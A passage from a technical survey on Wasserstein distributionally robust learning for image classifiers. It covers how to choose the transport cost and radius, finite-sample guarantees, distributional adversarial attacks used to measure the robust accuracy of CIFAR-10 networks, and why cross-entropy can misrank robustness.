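$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le T+k\,W(\hat P,Q)\quad\text{for every } Q.$$

Here k plays the role of λ, so the method sets the penalty automatically. Cui and colleagues turn this into a regulariser for deep networks, which outperformed ordinary training with the same weight decay on medical images. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the transport cost of changing a label.

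### What a learned cost can hide

Most of these methods assign a high transport cost to changing whatever determines the label. But an attacker wants to change the network's answer, so those may be the changes the attacker makes. In the two-input example, training with weights of 1 and 9 guarantees that the loss of the model β = (1, 2) rises by at most 1.20, but an attacker whose real limit is a Euclidean length of 1 can raise it by 2.24. An infinite transport cost is worse, since training then gives no protection in that direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that if the prior predictors span every direction, the adversary cannot move anything, and robust training becomes ordinary training.

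One reply is that these costs were not designed to defend against attacks. Volpi and colleagues explicitly target larger changes in the kind of image rather than imperceptible attacks. Blanchet, Liu and their colleagues tested on new samples or shifted populations. A change of season is not chosen to exploit a network's weak spots, so it may be reasonable to rule out shifts that past data make implausible. The reply is fair, but it means that these results are not evidence of pointwise robust accuracy.

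Other researchers have tried to guard against a badly learned cost. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) applies robust optimisation to the metric learning itself, in case some of the similar and dissimilar pairs are wrong. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), a monograph, describes a version that allows for errors in triplets, each of which specifies that one example should be closer to a second than to a third. This helps with noisy pairs but not against an attacker, because even correct pairs lead to a high transport cost in the directions that distinguish the labels.

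Using cross-validation to tune a finite addition to the transport cost, as in the representation-aware method, has a similar limit. This approach protects against prior knowledge that does not fit the data, but the held-out examples contain no attacks, so tuning on them cannot identify a direction that only an attacker would use.

The transport cost can also be set low for changes that the model should withstand. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) gives two methods for learning from data which differences between people should not affect a decision, one for when the sensitive attribute is observed and one for when it is not. Training then makes the model's performance insensitive to those differences. The same approach would suit training against an attacker whose preferred changes are known.

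If they are not known, a cap on the weights at least preserves a guarantee. Suppose the transport cost per unit of squared Euclidean distance is between 1 and $w_{\max}$ in every direction. The weighted ball of radius δ then contains the Euclidean ball of radius $\delta/\sqrt{w_{\max}}$. With weights of up to 9, covering a Euclidean radius of 0.5 requires δ = 1.5, which lets the training adversary move inputs with weight 1 three times as far as the attacker could.

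## How large must the radius be to cover sampling error?

After choosing the ground cost, the user still has to choose the radius δ. If δ is meant to cover sampling error, the user can estimate a value statistically, because a random sample of size n tends to lie a predictable distance from the distribution P it was drawn from.

### Making the ball contain the true distribution

The original recipe, from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, makes δ large enough for the ball to contain P with high probability, so that the worst-case loss bounds the true loss of every network at once. They took the radius from a concentration inequality by Fournier and Guillin, which Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, restates for order 1. If η is the acceptable probability of failure and the data have d > 2 dimensions, then for large enough n

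$$\delta=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly the tails of $P$ decay. Images meet the tail condition because pixel values have a fixed range.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 pixel values each, so the factor $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, compared with 1 for a training set of one image. Halving the radius would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data.

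The radius must be large because a training sample leaves almost all of a high-dimensional space empty. Suppose each image were random noise, with 3,072 pixel values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The images within an l∞ distance of 0.49 of a given training image would fill at most $0.98^{3072}$ of the space, or about $10^{-27}$. The neighbourhoods of 50,000 training images would together contain fewer than one in $10^{22}$ new images. Turning the image distribution P into the training sample therefore requires moving nearly all the mass at least 0.49, which is about 16 times the usual attack radius of 8/255.

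Photographs are much more regular than noise, so they occupy a set whose dimension is smaller than the number of pixel values. Kim and Kwon use a version of the rate that depends on this smaller dimension. Even if photographs varied in only 30 dimensions, the factor for 50,000 images would be 0.70, and halving the radius would take a billion times as much data.

In 2023, Bai and colleagues used Fournier and Guillin's result to extend their accuracy bounds for CIFAR-10 networks to unseen data. Their guarantee applies to deep networks, but it has to allow for the same large distance between the sample and P.

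### How the order and the label price affect coverage

The order p matters too. Suppose the data form two tight clusters a distance of 1 apart, and P puts half its mass on each. A sample of 10,000 will typically split about 5,050 to 4,950, so 0.5% of the mass has to move from one cluster to the other. The distance from the sample to P is then about 0.005 for p = 1, 0.07 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. As the sample size n grows, this distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for p = 1 and like $n^{-1/4}$ for p = 2, but for p = ∞ it stays at 1 unless the sample splits exactly in half.

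Per-example training uses p = ∞, so it is poorly suited to covering sampling error in this way. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, make the same point, noting that the radii needed for meaningful guarantees at this order are typically too large. There are exceptions. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a radius for p = ∞ in one dimension,

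$$\delta=\frac1m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where m is the lowest probability density anywhere between the smallest and largest possible values. Two separate clusters have m = 0, and the formula then gives no finite radius.

An infinite transport cost for label changes causes a similar problem at every Wasserstein order. If the class proportions of P differ even slightly from those of the training set, P is infinitely far away and no finite radius can cover it. This problem does not arise for CIFAR-10 if one assumes P is balanced, because the training set has exactly 5,000 images per class. For a dataset drawn at random, the user needs a finite transport cost for label changes or a guarantee that treats the class proportions as known.

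### A valid bound without coverage

The worst-case loss can exceed the trained model's true loss even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution P. In Guo's 4,000 simulated investment portfolio problems, each with five assets and 25 past observations, one method set the radius by bootstrap, resampling the observations to estimate how much the sample varies. The average radius was 0.029. By a rough numerical approximation of the distance, the ball contained P in none of the problems, but the worst-case loss was still an upper bound on the true loss in all of them.

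The reason is that a model's average loss is a single number, and sample averages converge at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Take one fixed network whose loss has standard deviation s across examples. In only about 5% of samples does the training loss fall short of the true loss by more than $1.64\,s/\sqrt n$. By the first-order formula, the worst-case loss exceeds the training loss by about δΥ, where Υ is the average size of the input gradient (in the dual norm, with the exponent q). The worst-case loss is therefore a valid upper bound in about 95% of samples if

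$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1.64\,s}{\Upsilon\sqrt n}.$$

The exponent no longer depends on the number of dimensions. This calculation assumes that the radius is small enough for the first-order formula to hold, and that the network was chosen before anyone saw the data.

### Profile inference

Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy derived the rate $n^{-1/2}$ by a different method, robust Wasserstein profile inference. They require the ball to contain at least one distribution for which θ*, the optimal parameters under P, are also optimal. That distribution need not otherwise resemble P.

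At the optimum, the average gradient of the loss in θ is zero. The profile is the distance from the training sample to the nearest distribution that satisfies this condition at θ*:

$$R_n(\theta^*)=\inf\big\{W_p(\hat P,Q):\ \mathbb E_Q[\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*;x,y)]=0\big\}.$$

The parameters θ* minimize the expected loss under the true distribution. The distance from the empirical distribution to the nearest distribution for which θ* is optimal varies from sample to sample. The user derives the large-sample distribution of this distance and sets the radius δ to its 95th percentile. In about 95% of samples, the ball then contains a distribution for which θ* is optimal, so the parameters that are optimal for some distribution in the ball form a 95% confidence region for θ*. Since θ* is unknown, the percentile has to be estimated or bounded from above.

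One can compute the profile by hand when the task is to estimate an average image. The loss is $\|x-\theta\|_2^2$, θ* is the true mean μ, and the condition is that Q has mean μ. Shifting every training image by the difference between μ and the sample mean meets this condition at the lowest transport cost. The profile is therefore the length of that difference, for any order p.

Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so with 50,000 images the error in the mean of one pixel value is typically about 0.0011. Across all 3,072 pixel values, the error has an l2 norm of about 0.062. In the l∞ norm, the profile is below 0.005 in at least 95% of samples. Both are far smaller than the distance needed to cover P.

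The method gives a regularisation weight for linear and logistic regression without cross-validation, but it does not carry over to deep networks. Many settings of a deep network's weights compute the same function, so there is no single θ* to cover, and the gradient is also zero at poor solutions.

### Guarantees that hold for a whole family of networks

Training tends to select networks whose loss on the sample happens to be low, so a calculation for one fixed network is too optimistic. A guarantee must instead hold for every network that training could have chosen. Rui Gao proved such finite-sample guarantees for broad classes of losses. Long and colleagues summarise his result as showing that the radius balances the training loss against the variation of the loss. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick then obtained exact bounds, but only for squared distances and under restrictive growth and compactness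 conditions.

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed most of these restrictions. Their theorem covers deep networks, including those with ReLU activations and max-pooling. It assumes that the inputs and the weights are confined to bounded sets, that the loss is continuous, and that the transport cost is finite and continuous. The last condition rules out an infinite price on label changes, though any finite price will do. With probability at least 1 − η, the worst-case loss is then at least the true loss, for every network in the family, provided that

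$$\delta^p>\frac{A}{\sqrt n},\qquad A=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_0}\Big)\Big(I+\frac2{\lambda_0}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_0}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\eta}.$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss, and $I$ measures how many distinguishable loss functions the family contains. The constant $\lambda_0$ is a positive lower bound on the penalty $\lambda$ in the dual problem.

The theorem also requires a minimum number of examples, which grows as a critical value of $\delta^p$ shrinks. With the other constants fixed, halving the critical value quadruples this minimum. Each network has an average cost of moving every example to the nearest input with the highest possible loss, and the critical value is the smallest such average in the family. For the earlier network with four images at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from an error, the average is 3 at order 1, so an adversary with δ = 3 can turn every image into an error.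 When $\delta^p$ exceeds the critical value, the worst-case loss of at least one network equals its maximum loss, so the bound for that network is uninformative.

Le and Malick also bound how far the worst-case loss can exceed the true loss. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, and δ is well below the critical value, the excess is at most $K(\delta^p+A/\sqrt n)^{1/p}$. They extend the theory to transport costs with an entropy term, such as the Sinkhorn distance. The guarantee is then inexact, and $\delta^p$ has to exceed the transport cost of the random noise that the entropy term adds.

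### Why 1.1/255 is not a recommendation

The theorem bounds $\delta^p$, so the rate for $\delta$ depends on the order $p$. The factors below are for CIFAR-10, with every constant set to 1.

| What the radius must achieve | Rate for δ | Value for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contain P, with d = 3,072 | $n^{-1/d}$ | 0.996, or 254/255 |
| Bound the true loss, by the theorem at p = 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.067, or 17/255 |
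| Bound the true loss, by the theorem at p = 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0045, or 1.1/255 |

The constants are not 1, so the radius must be larger than the last value, which looks like a practical l∞ radius. Suppose the loss never exceeds 1, and I and $\lambda_0$ are both 1, which is optimistic for a network. With η = 5%, A is about 293, and $\delta^p$ would have to exceed 1.3. If the critical value is 1, the theorem also requires about 2.6 million examples, roughly 50 times as many as CIFAR-10 has.

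Realistic values can be much worse. For logistic regression, Le and Malick prove a lower bound on $\lambda_0$ that falls exponentially with the product of the size of the data and the size of the weights. If that product is 10 and the weight vector has length at least 1, the bound guarantees only that A is below about 3 trillion.

A network with 10 million 16-bit weights has $2^{160,000,000}$ possible settings. To cover all of them, the 1.64 in the formula for one network has to rise to about 15,000. With s/Υ = 1 in the l2 norm, δ would then be about 67, which is larger than the distance between any two CIFAR-10 images (at most 55.4). This count is crude. More refined theory counts networks that behave alike only once, so the required radius may be far smaller, but the rate alone doesn't determine it.

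The required radius also depends on the ground norm. In the formula for one network, Υ uses the dual norm of the gradient. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, its l1 norm is 55.4 times its l2 norm, so the l∞ radius is 55.4 times smaller than the l2 radius for the same guarantee. A rate in n does not depend on the scale of the pixel values, so it would be the same if they ran from 0 to 255.

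### Cross-validated and valid radii in quantile regression

If the constants are out of reach, one can find the smallest valid radius by simulation and compare it with what practitioners choose. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, did this for linear models that predict a quantile of an outcome, such as the level of demand that 70% of days stay below. They simulated data with 30 inputs and between 10 and 10,000 training examples, used p = 2 with the l2 norm, and repeated each setting 100 times. For each sample size they recorded three radii:

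- the average radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation
- the average radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 test examples
- the smallest radius whose worst-case loss bounded the true loss in at least 95% of the trials

All three radii shrank roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. This agreement was not guaranteed, because cross-validation selects a radius for low loss rather than for a valid bound. It is therefore sensible to rescale a tuned radius in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ when the sample size $n$ changes.

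The same experiment shows how loose the theoretical constants are. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, for every order p. The dimension d does not affect the exponent, but it still affects the constant, which contains the term $360\sqrt{d+2}$. With 30 inputs, 10,000 examples and the 70% quantile, that term alone gives a radius of 47, while the largest candidate radius in their simulations was 2.

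A radius that shrinks at the right rate can still be too large in practice. Another simulation, with 30 inputs, used a radius proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ for several orders and norms. With order p = 1 and the l∞ norm, the strongest adversary tested, models trained on small samples were hardly better than one that ignores all the inputs. Results were better with p = ∞ and the same norm. None of this involved a neural network, and the proof assumes that the loss depends on the inputs through a linear function.

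### Learned and conformal radii

Guo predicts the radius instead of using the universal formula. One model estimates the distribution at the centre of the ball, and a second estimates how far that centre is from the true distribution, using features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data. The second model can be wrong, so Guo corrects its estimates with split conformal prediction, which needs a collection of separate problems with known answers.

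The error on each calibration problem is the true distance minus the predicted distance. With 99 calibration problems and a target of 95%, the radius for a new problem is its predicted distance plus the 95th smallest error. If the new problem comes from the same source as the calibration problems, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the radius covers the true distance at least 95% of the time.

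In the portfolio problems, the correction raised coverage from 80.9% to 95.3% while increasing the average radius only from 0.130 to 0.138. A fixed radius covered every case but was eight times as large. Despite these differences in coverage, the differences in portfolio performance were negligible. In a second set of experiments, on how much stock a retailer should order, the radius only added a constant to the worst-case cost, so it did not affect the decision.

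The guarantee also depends on new problems resembling the old ones. When Guo deliberately gave the central model the wrong form, coverage fell to 19.4%. Setting a radius for an image classifier this way would require many comparable image datasets whose true distributions are known. Guo's theory allows general losses, but none of the experiments involved training robust networks.

Long and colleagues use conformal prediction differently, on the scores a finished model assigns to its predictions. They want a threshold that a new score will stay below with, say, 90% probability. The 90th percentile of past scores is too optimistic because of sampling error. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using a higher percentile, while the Wasserstein method keeps the 90th percentile and adds δ to the score.

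With 1,000 past scores and 95% confidence, a simple version of the conformal correction uses the 93.9th percentile, which can be computed without knowing how the scores are distributed. Computing the Wasserstein radius for p = ∞ requires the minimum density m. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and m = 0.1, the radius is 0.43, almost half the range. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as the default when the new data come from the same distribution. A tuned Wasserstein radius may do better with few scores and heavy tails, but tuning it loses the guarantee. They also observe that the constants in such formulas can rarely be computed, so practitioners choose the radius by validation.

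Their tests include image classification and multiple-choice question answering, so the method does apply to deep networks. However, it adjusts the threshold on a trained network's scores and has no role in robust training.

### Sampling error when the radius is already fixed

Even when an attack budget fixes δ in advance, sampling error may make the robust loss on the training set a poor estimate of the robust loss on the whole population. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues addresses this problem for squared Euclidean costs.

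Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove bounds for a much wider class of costs. One example lets an image move up to ε for free and charges only for the excess. Such costs lie between a hard per-example limit and an ordinary Wasserstein cost, and the infinite price on label changes is allowed. For losses between 0 and M, the lowest achievable robust loss on the sample differs from that on the population by at most

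$$2D_n+t\quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-2\exp(-2nt^2/M^2).$$

For M = 1 and 50,000 examples, t is only 0.006 at 95% confidence. The main obstacle is $D_n$, which measures the complexity of the family of networks. The theorem applies to deep networks if their loss is bounded and changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of input distance. It shows that a large enough sample gives reliable information about the population even when δ stays fixed, but it does not provide a way to choose δ.

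Kim and Kwon study the random error in more detail for their idealised learner. If the dual problem has a unique solution, the lowest robust error on a sample follows a normal distribution for large n, with a spread proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. The distribution is centred on the average of this error over possible samples, which may differ from the robust error on the population. They remove that bias by studying a smoothed problem, which adds random noise to both the sample and the population.

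Their bound on how much worse the learned classifier is than the best one still shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. With no restriction on the classifier, the bound has to rely on the distance between P and the sample. Le and Malick get a better rate, but it requires a parametric family, such as networks of a fixed design. They say it is unclear whether one can avoid the dependence on dimension otherwise. The limit theorems do not cover trained networks.

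### Sampling error and an attacker together

Adversarially trained models overfit more severely than ordinary ones, so a user who is concerned about attacks usually has to account for sampling error too. The simplest solution, from Staib and Jegelka, is to add the radius for attacks to the radius for sampling error. Selvi and colleagues instead keep the two separate for logistic regression. In their model, an attacker moves each test example by up to ε, and the distribution of unattacked examples lies within order-1 Wasserstein distance δ of the training sample.

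For a linear classifier with weights β, an attack lowers every margin $m_i=y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. The attacked loss is still convex and still has a slope of at most $\|\beta\|_*$ in the input, so the earlier formula for logistic regression applies to it. If both adversaries use the same norm and labels cannot change, the training objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\big)+\delta\|\beta\|_*.$$

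Consider two examples with margins 3 and 0.5, and let $\|\beta\|_*=2$, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The ordinary loss averages 0.26 and this objective is 0.75. Adding the radii to get a single ball of order 1 with radius 0.6 is safe, but it nearly doubles the worst-case loss, to 1.46, because the adversary can concentrate the attacker's allowance on a few examples and move them much further than 0.5.

Selvi and colleagues shrink the ball around the training sample further by using a second dataset, such as synthetic data or records from another region. If the distribution that generated it is within a known distance of P, then P also lies in a ball around the second dataset. The adversary can choose only distributions in both balls, and this smaller set gives the same protection against sampling error. This problem is NP-hard even without an attacker, so they solve a convex relaxation, which outperformed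 the competing methods on standard datasets.

Selvi and colleagues choose the radii by cross-validation. Setting them from theory would require the distance between P and the source of the second dataset, and the error in estimating that distance from image samples also shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/d}$. Their method covers only logistic regression. For neural networks, they know of one approach that handles both problems exactly, by Bennouna and co-authors in 2023. It perturbs each example within a fixed bound and covers sampling error by reweighting the examples, so it needs no Wasserstein radius for that error.

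## How is robustness to a Wasserstein adversary measured?

Measuring how a particular deep network behaves under attack requires attacking it, using the ground norm, order and radius of the threat it should withstand. Formulas for sampling error can help in choosing a radius, but they cannot replace this test.

For years, hardly anyone tested networks against a distributional adversary. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that even papers that used such an adversary to motivate their training tested their networks with per-example attacks. PGD was readily available, but no standard attack of finite order existed. The practice continued in 2025, when Wang tuned Sinkhorn and Wasserstein training to keep perturbations within 4% of the average l2 length of an image, then tested the networks with an l2 attack that bounds each image separately. On MNIST, an entropy weight of 0.1 worked best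 against weak attacks and a weight of 1 against stronger ones. These results help a user who expects per-example attacks, but they don't show how the networks would perform against an adversary of finite order.

Per-example (pointwise) robust accuracy is an upper bound on distributional robust accuracy, but the gap between them varies a lot from network to network. In the CIFAR-10 results of Bai and colleagues, with an l∞ radius of 8/255, a large 70-layer network had 66.58% pointwise robust accuracy and a small 18-layer one had 58.63%. Against an adversary of order 2, the large network fell to 47.97% and the small one to 51.17%. A leaderboard based on pointwise accuracy would therefore rank the large network higher, even though it is less accurate against the order-2 adversary.

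### Attacking the whole test set at once

The 2023 attack extends PGD to finite orders by means of the first-order formula. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss at the current position of test image i. One step is

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\Big(\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}h(g_i),$$

where α is the step size, Υ is the average gradient size over the test set (with the exponent q, as before), and h(g) is the movement of length 1 that raises the loss fastest. At order 2, an image with twice the gradient moves twice as far.

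If a step takes the dataset out of the ball, a projection multiplies every displacement by δ/d, where d is the distance between the original and perturbed datasets. Suppose two images have moved by 6/255 and 12/255, and δ is 8/255. At order 2, d is about 9.5/255, so the projection shortens the displacements to about 5.1/255 and 10.1/255.

Strictly, d should be the Wasserstein distance, which requires finding the pairing of 10,000 original images with 10,000 perturbed ones that has the lowest transport cost. Because solving that problem at every step takes a lot of computation, Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version. This pairing can only overstate the distance, so the attack stays inside the ball but may not use the full radius.

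### A loss that ignores images already misclassified

A per-example attacker has a separate budget for each image, so it loses nothing by continuing to perturb an image that the network already misclassifies. Under an order-2 Wasserstein constraint, that extra perturbation leaves less budget for other images, because all images share one budget.

Cross-entropy makes this problem severe. A two-class network might classify one image correctly, with the true label's score 3 above the other, and misclassify a second image by the same margin. If the scores of both images are equally sensitive to the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is 20 times as large at the misclassified image. The attack then moves that image 20 times as far and, because order 2 squares the distances, uses about 400 times as much of the budget on it.

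AutoAttack also uses a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the scores sorted as $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}\ge\dots$, its value for a correctly classified image is

$$-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The DLR loss divides by a difference of scores, so a network cannot weaken the attack merely by scaling its scores. But the loss keeps rising after an image crosses the decision boundary, so maximizing it also moves images farther than is needed to misclassify them. Bai and colleagues set the loss to zero for every misclassified image. The gradient of this rectified loss is zero for those images, so the attack does not move them.

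The difference is large. These are average accuracies for the leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench:

| Norm and radius | AutoAttack, p = ∞ | Cross-entropy, p = 2 | DLR, p = 2 | Rectified DLR, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| l2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

Accuracy under the stronger order-2 adversary should never be higher than under AutoAttack. In the l∞ row, it is higher with both the cross-entropy and plain DLR losses, which is a sign of a weak attack rather than a robust network. Only the rectified loss lowered accuracy as expected, by 12 points for l∞ and 14 for l2.

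### Estimates from a single gradient

The 50-step attacks took between 1 and 12 hours on one GPU, so Bai and colleagues also derived bounds that need only one gradient per image. Let A be the clean accuracy, $A_\delta$ the distributional robust accuracy, C the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. Suppose the adversary changes the proportions of the two groups but hardly changes the average loss within each. Every newly misclassified image then adds about W − C to the total loss. Since the adversary can raise the average loss by at most V(δ) − V(0),

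$$A-A_\delta\ \le\ \frac{V(\delta)-V(0)}{W-C}\ \approx\ \frac{\delta\Upsilon}{W-C}.$$

With A = 90%, C = 0.2, W = 2.0 and δΥ = 0.18, the accuracy falls by at most 10 points, to 80%. The upper bound is the accuracy after a single step of the attack. On the largest networks, computing both bounds for 100 images took 1.5 seconds, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack.

The assumption about the two groups is strong. An image just past the boundary can have a loss as low as 0.69. In the example, pushing a typical correct image that far raises its loss by about 0.5 instead of 1.8, so the same total increase in loss could produce more than three times as many errors. The first-order formula also understates V(δ) at larger radii. At 8/255 in the l∞ norm, the supposed lower bound exceeded the AutoAttack accuracy for some networks, which a true lower bound cannot do.

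The estimates are more useful at smaller radii, though less so for order 2. One network on the leaderboard kept 86.8% of its clean accuracy under per-example attacks of 4/255, and the bounds were 85.4% and 89.2%. Against order 2 at only 1/255, it kept 95.8%, with bounds of 84.2% and 97.6%. Replacing the first-order estimate of V(δ) with the loss reached by a 5-step or 50-step attack can tighten the lower bound. That loss may still fall short of the true worst case, so the result is an estimate and not a certificate.

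### Finding errors first and allocating mass afterwards

If one knew how far each image lies from the nearest input that the network gets wrong, there would be no need to search over distributions. By the knapsack argument of Ho-Nguyen and Wright, illustrated earlier with four images, the adversary flips the nearest images first until its budget runs out. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of ⟨β, x⟩ + b, the distance of a correctly classified example is

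$$\frac{y\,(\langle\beta,x\rangle+b)}{\|\beta\|_*},$$

so sorting the test examples gives the exact distributional robust accuracy. For a deep network, someone has to search for the nearest errors.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) turns this into a two-stage attack. The 2023 attack moves all of an image's mass to one destination, so it uses budget on images that end up closer to the boundary without crossing it, and on images that move further than they need to. The newer attack separates finding destinations from choosing which images to send there.

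The first stage treats each correctly classified image separately. For CIFAR-10, it selects the three wrong labels with the highest scores. For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of length δ/4 in the direction that raises that label's score fastest relative to the true label's. These steps can reach as far as 4δ from the original image, well beyond the limit of a per-example attack. When the network's prediction becomes wrong, the search halves the interval between the last correct point and the first error eight times to locate the boundary closely. It keeps the error nearest to the original image.

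In the second stage, let $x_{ij}$ be the j-th candidate destination for image i, at distance $d_{ij}$, with the original image always among the candidates. A linear program chooses how much mass $w_{ij}$ to send to each:

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,L(\theta;x_{ij},y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jw_{ij}=\frac1n,\qquad\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,d_{ij}^{\,p}\le\delta^p.$$

For accuracy, L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. At p = ∞ the images do not share a budget, so the adversary moves each one to its worst candidate within δ.

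Le and colleagues also took candidates from several other attacks, running them at radii δ and 4δ and refining the errors by the same halving procedure. With candidates from the 2023 attack, the average order-2 accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 was 33.63%, compared with about 45.6% for the 2023 attack on its own. With candidates from the new search, it was 29.52%. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching at a larger radius, refining the errors and allocating the mass, and only about four points came from the new search. The new search was also faster, averaging 21 minutes per network compared with 49 for the 2023 attack.

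At order 2, the new search gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all 18 networks tested, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At p = ∞, however, it left a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 58.54% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with 55.54%, so AutoAttack remains the better test of pointwise robustness. The search as written also does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so some of the adversarial examples it finds may not be valid images.

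The results for four of the CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at an l∞ radius of 8/255, depend on the order p and the attack. The p = ∞ column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks in the main comparison, and the p = 1 column uses the two-stage attack with the new search.

| Network | Clean | p = ∞ | p = 2, 2023 attack | p = 2, two-stage | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 58.72% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
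| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.72% | 56.80% | 39.47% | 25.74% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 65.84% | 52.38% | 40.76% | 27.69% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 56.01% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |

The second and third networks swap ranks at order 2 when the attack improves. The WideResNet-82-8 leads by more than four points under the 2023 attack but trails by one point under the two-stage attack. Both attacks, like any attack, give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the bound may be looser for one network than for another. The linear program is exact for the candidates it receives, but a better search could find nearer errors.

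The adversary gains mainly by leaving the hardest images alone and moving the others slightly beyond the per-example limit, not by moving a few images very far. The two-stage attack flips about 51% of the test images for the WideResNet-94-16. With a radius of 8/255 at order 2, the root-mean-square movement of those images can be at most 8/255 divided by √0.51, or about 11/255.

### When the worst-case loss ranks networks wrongly

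Networks usually train on cross-entropy rather than on the error rate. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case cross-entropy, even if it could be computed exactly, may not rank trained networks in the same order as their worst-case error rate.

Their first theorem asks which losses always rank classifiers by distributional robust accuracy, whatever the sample, the radius and the pair of classifiers. The only ones that do so have the form

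$$L=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{error}],\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ may depend on the true label but not on the scores. Such a loss is the error rate in other units. The offsets make no difference to the ranking because the adversary cannot change labels, so they add the same constant for every classifier.

Cross-entropy fails as a measure of robustness because equally robust classifiers can have different worst-case losses. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every image a score of t for the true label and 0 for the other, and moving the image doesn't change these scores. The robust error is zero for any t > 0, but the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is nearly 0 for a large t and nearly 0.69 for a small one. A classifier that makes a few errors but is very confident elsewhere can therefore have a lower loss than one that is always right by a narrow margin.

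The second theorem shows that the disagreement can be almost total. It covers cross-entropy, DLR and many other losses that depend on the margin, at every order and every positive radius. The construction for order 2 needs only one training image:

- Classifier A has t = 0.01 everywhere. It is never wrong, and its worst-case loss is 0.688.
- Classifier B is almost certain of the right label everywhere except at one point, at a distance of 1.005δ from the image. There the two scores tie, which counts as an error and has a loss of 0.693.

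Moving all the mass to the bad point would exceed the budget, but the adversary can move 99% of it. B then has a robust error of 99% but a worst-case cross-entropy of only 0.686, which is lower than A's, even though A has perfect robust accuracy. At p = ∞, the proof places the remaining 1% of the mass on a second training image that is too far from the bad point to be moved there.

No one would train a classifier like B, whose scores jump at a single point. The theorems allow any measurable function, so they prove that the disagreement can happen but not how often it does. A low cross-entropy also limits the disagreement. Every error incurs a loss of at least 0.69, so a network with a worst-case loss of 0.1 can have a worst-case error at most about 14 points above that of a network with a higher loss. This limit helps little at the accuracies in the table. The best of the four networks gets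 at least 57% of the mass wrong at order 2, so its worst-case cross-entropy is at least 0.40 and the limit is no tighter than 57 points.

The CIFAR-10 evidence for a reversal on real data is modest. Le and colleagues compared one ResNet-18 with eight other networks, maximising the error rate and the cross-entropy separately over the same candidate images. On the test set, the two measures ranked the networks differently in only one of the eight pairs, at every order shown. The candidates came from a search for errors near the boundary, where cross-entropy is not at its highest, so a search aimed at cross-entropy might change that count.

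They also produced total disagreement for all eight pairs, but each time the dataset was a single hand-picked test image. One network misclassified the image with a moderate loss, while the other classified it and all its perturbed candidates correctly with a higher loss. This confirms that trained networks can behave like the classifiers in the proof on particular images, but not that they do so on average over a dataset.

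### Choosing a radius on validation data

One disagreement in eight matters when a user trains several networks at different radii and keeps the one with the best validation score. Suppose the same attack makes the first network misclassify 40% of the validation images and the second 30%. Both have an average loss of 1.2 on the images they misclassify, but the first is more confident when it is right, with an average loss of 0.2 on the remaining images compared with 0.5 for the second. Over all the images, the average losses are 0.60 and 0.71, so a user who chooses by loss keeps the less robust network. Cross-entropy can still guide the weight updates, but the user should choose between finished networks by their accuracy under attack.

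The test radius must also be the same for every network. Any network's worst-case loss rises with the radius δ, so scoring each network at its own training radius favours the one trained at the smallest radius, even if it is not the most robust. For the same reason, the penalised losses of networks trained with different λ are not comparable.

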